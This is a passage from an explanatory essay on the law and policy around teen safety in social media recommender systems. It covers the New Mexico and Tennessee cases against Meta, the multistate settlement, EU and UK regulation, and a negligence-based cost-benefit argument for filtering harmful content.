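After the jury's verdict, Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), an expert witness for the state, calls this the first such finding against a social media platform.

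Meta compared its services to a factory to argue that a court may stop pollution but may not close the plant. Judge Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the services as the factory, posts and adverts as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and prevention.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and expert witness on social media algorithms, told the court that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, optimise for education, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. He added that an algorithm gets better at whatever it optimises for, so it could improve at these goals as it now improves at engagement. Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that those features harmed teenagers.

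He nevertheless granted "no abatement relief" on the design of Meta's algorithms, reasoning that the state's requests were vague and aspirational, would have interfered unreasonably with Meta's business, and would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230. He also declined to restrict endless scrolling and automatic play, partly because restricting one company would put it at a disadvantage.

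The order does restrict some recommendations. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with it. So Biedscheid left the ranking of posts alone but not the suggestion of people, which he thought created the most serious risk of exploitation. His other measures work around the feed:

- no notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or in school hours, with some exceptions
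- hidden counts of likes unless a parent agrees to show them
- a limit of 90 hours a month for minors across Facebook and Instagram
- regular notices about risks, including how to reset a feed that has narrowed to one subject

The ruling is in some tension with itself, because Biedscheid treated the features as Meta's own conduct rather than other people's speech when deciding whether the state could sue, but treated the ranking as too close to speech for him to order changes to it. This is defensible, since making a company pay for harm is less intrusive than telling it how to arrange posts. But Goldman could fairly say that the problem of separating design from publication had returned at the end of the case.

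Vagueness is a practical problem for people who want user welfare as the objective. A court can check whether Meta sent a notification at midnight, but it can't easily check whether a ranking "incorporates well-being" unless someone first specifies which measure to use and how much it should count.

*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the order. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, welcomed the hiding of likes but was disappointed that the judge had left in place features she considers important causes of problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said that the evidence on any one feature will be weaker than that on all of them together. If she is right, removing a few features may achieve less than critics hope. The measures apply only in New Mexico,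 and Meta said it would appeal.

KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment historic but blamed decades-old laws for limiting what his office could do. Biedscheid also thought that features used across the whole industry were a matter for legislators. In 2024, New York and California passed laws restricting personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. These laws regulate the use of behavioural data in ranking much more directly than Biedscheid's order does.

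### Tennessee and the settlements

Tennessee took Meta to trial, accusing it of concealing harm to teenagers. The state's attorney general told the jury that Meta's own researchers had found the harm but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*.

The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). That may well be true over several years, since parents and advertisers dislike scandals, and YouTube's watch time rose slightly after it demoted sensational videos. But if safety is profitable, the company can't also argue that it costs too much. Facebook's experience with demoting bad posts suggests that safety isn't always profitable in the weeks a typical test lasts, which is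 when engineers decide what to launch.

Instagram's top data scientist told the same jury that the company aims to increase teenagers' "sessions", not the time they spend, though he admitted that time had been rising (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). The two aims differ, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that visits are better evidence than minutes of what a person wants. But a company can also raise visits by interrupting people with notifications, and a teenager who opens Instagram because her phone buzzed hasn't shown that she values what she finds there. A slide from 2020 in the New Mexico evidence has arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.

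The Tennessee case ended in August 2026 with a record settlement that included new safety rules, Hall reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (2026). That week Meta also settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement therefore shows which terms Meta was willing to accept but doesn't establish what the law would have required.

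Most of the best-known terms of Meta's consent judgment limit when and how long teenagers can use the company's apps. According to PPC Land (2026), the judgment cuts teenagers off after two hours a day, locks them out overnight and hides like counts by default. Meta has six months to make the changes, so they are due in early 2027.

One term does concern ranking. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that users must be able to choose a "non-personalized feed" and that an independent auditor will have wide access to information. A teenager can therefore opt out of ranking by prediction, but the term doesn't change what the personalised feed is optimised for if she stays. An auditor with good access may be more useful, because outsiders have had to guess at the weights in Meta's ranking.

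The settlement is also meant to address the risk that teenagers may just move to other platforms if only Meta limits their use. Orlando Weekly reports that Meta will pay only about 70% of the money unless TikTok and YouTube agree to comparable limits, including one hour a day. If they agree, Meta would tighten its own limits too. But this arrangement gives the states a financial interest in what Meta's rivals do. Meta said it wanted to "set a new industry standard" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

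### Europe and Britain

European law requires large platforms to address harm even if no one sues. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks, and they must reduce the risks, for example by adapting the algorithms. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

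The Act lets companies choose what their systems maximise. A platform may rank by engagement if it deals adequately with the risks, so in principle it can aim for accuracy and use filters to limit harm. A separate duty to keep minors safe goes further in practice. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission advised platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want to see than to what their behaviour implies. This advice concerns the objective itself, and it supports those who favour stated preferences over clicks. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duty.

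In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It named endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, which are largely the features that Biedscheid felt unable to change. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok can still respond before a final decision. If that decision goes against it, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

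Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closest to the filtering position. Services must use proportionate systems to prevent children from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, turned this duty into measures for recommenders, which have applied since July 2025. Riskier services should keep such content out of children's feeds and give less prominence to other content, including bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts.

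In the earlier example, a British service would have to filter out the extreme-dieting video if it encouraged an eating disorder, and demote the fitness challenge if it was highly likely to cause serious injury. It could then rank the recipe, the comedy and the football by predicted watching. The Act protects adults much less. Parliament dropped a proposed duty on content that is legal but harmful to adults, and the largest services have to offer adults optional controls instead.

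### Doing more than the law requires

None of these laws determines what a designer should aim for. A court needs evidence that can withstand cross-examination, a rule clear enough to enforce, and a remedy that respects free speech. A designer can change a ranking without meeting these requirements, by acting on a well-founded suspicion, testing the change on a small group, and reversing it if it doesn't help.

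The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. It may have prevented New Mexico from ordering Meta to adopt Narayanan's alternatives, but it protects Meta's freedom to adopt them. After *Moody*, a feed that a company ranks by its own judgment of what is good for teenagers is probably better protected than one ranked only by their behaviour. A company that cites free speech to resist being forced to change its feed therefore still has to explain why it doesn't change it voluntarily.

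Designers can also comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. A two-hour limit reduces how much a teenager sees, but a system that ranks videos by predicted viewing could still use those two hours to show her the ones she finds hardest to resist. Designers who treat enforcing the limit as their only duty would have no reason to examine how the system ranks videos.

A rule from negligence law helps to show how much care is reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone should take a precaution if:

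B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. In the teenager's example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lost 0.28 expected watches and prevented 0.63 expected harmful ones. If each lost watch counts as a burden of 1, the filter is justified when 0.63 × L is more than 0.28. This holds if a harmful watch is more than 0.44 times as bad as an ordinary watch is good, which hardly anyone would deny.

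The answer is less obvious if the company can't tell who is at risk. Suppose only one viewer in fifty is as vulnerable as this teenager, the video does the others no harm, and the filter applies to everyone. The burden per person is still 0.28, but the harm prevented falls to 0.63 / 50, or about 0.013. The filter is then justified only if a harmful watch is at least 22 times as bad as an ordinary one is good. That is easy to believe of advice on living without food, but not of a mildly upsetting film. The more a company knows about which users are vulnerable, the smaller the burden of protecting them and the harder it is to excuse failing to protect them.
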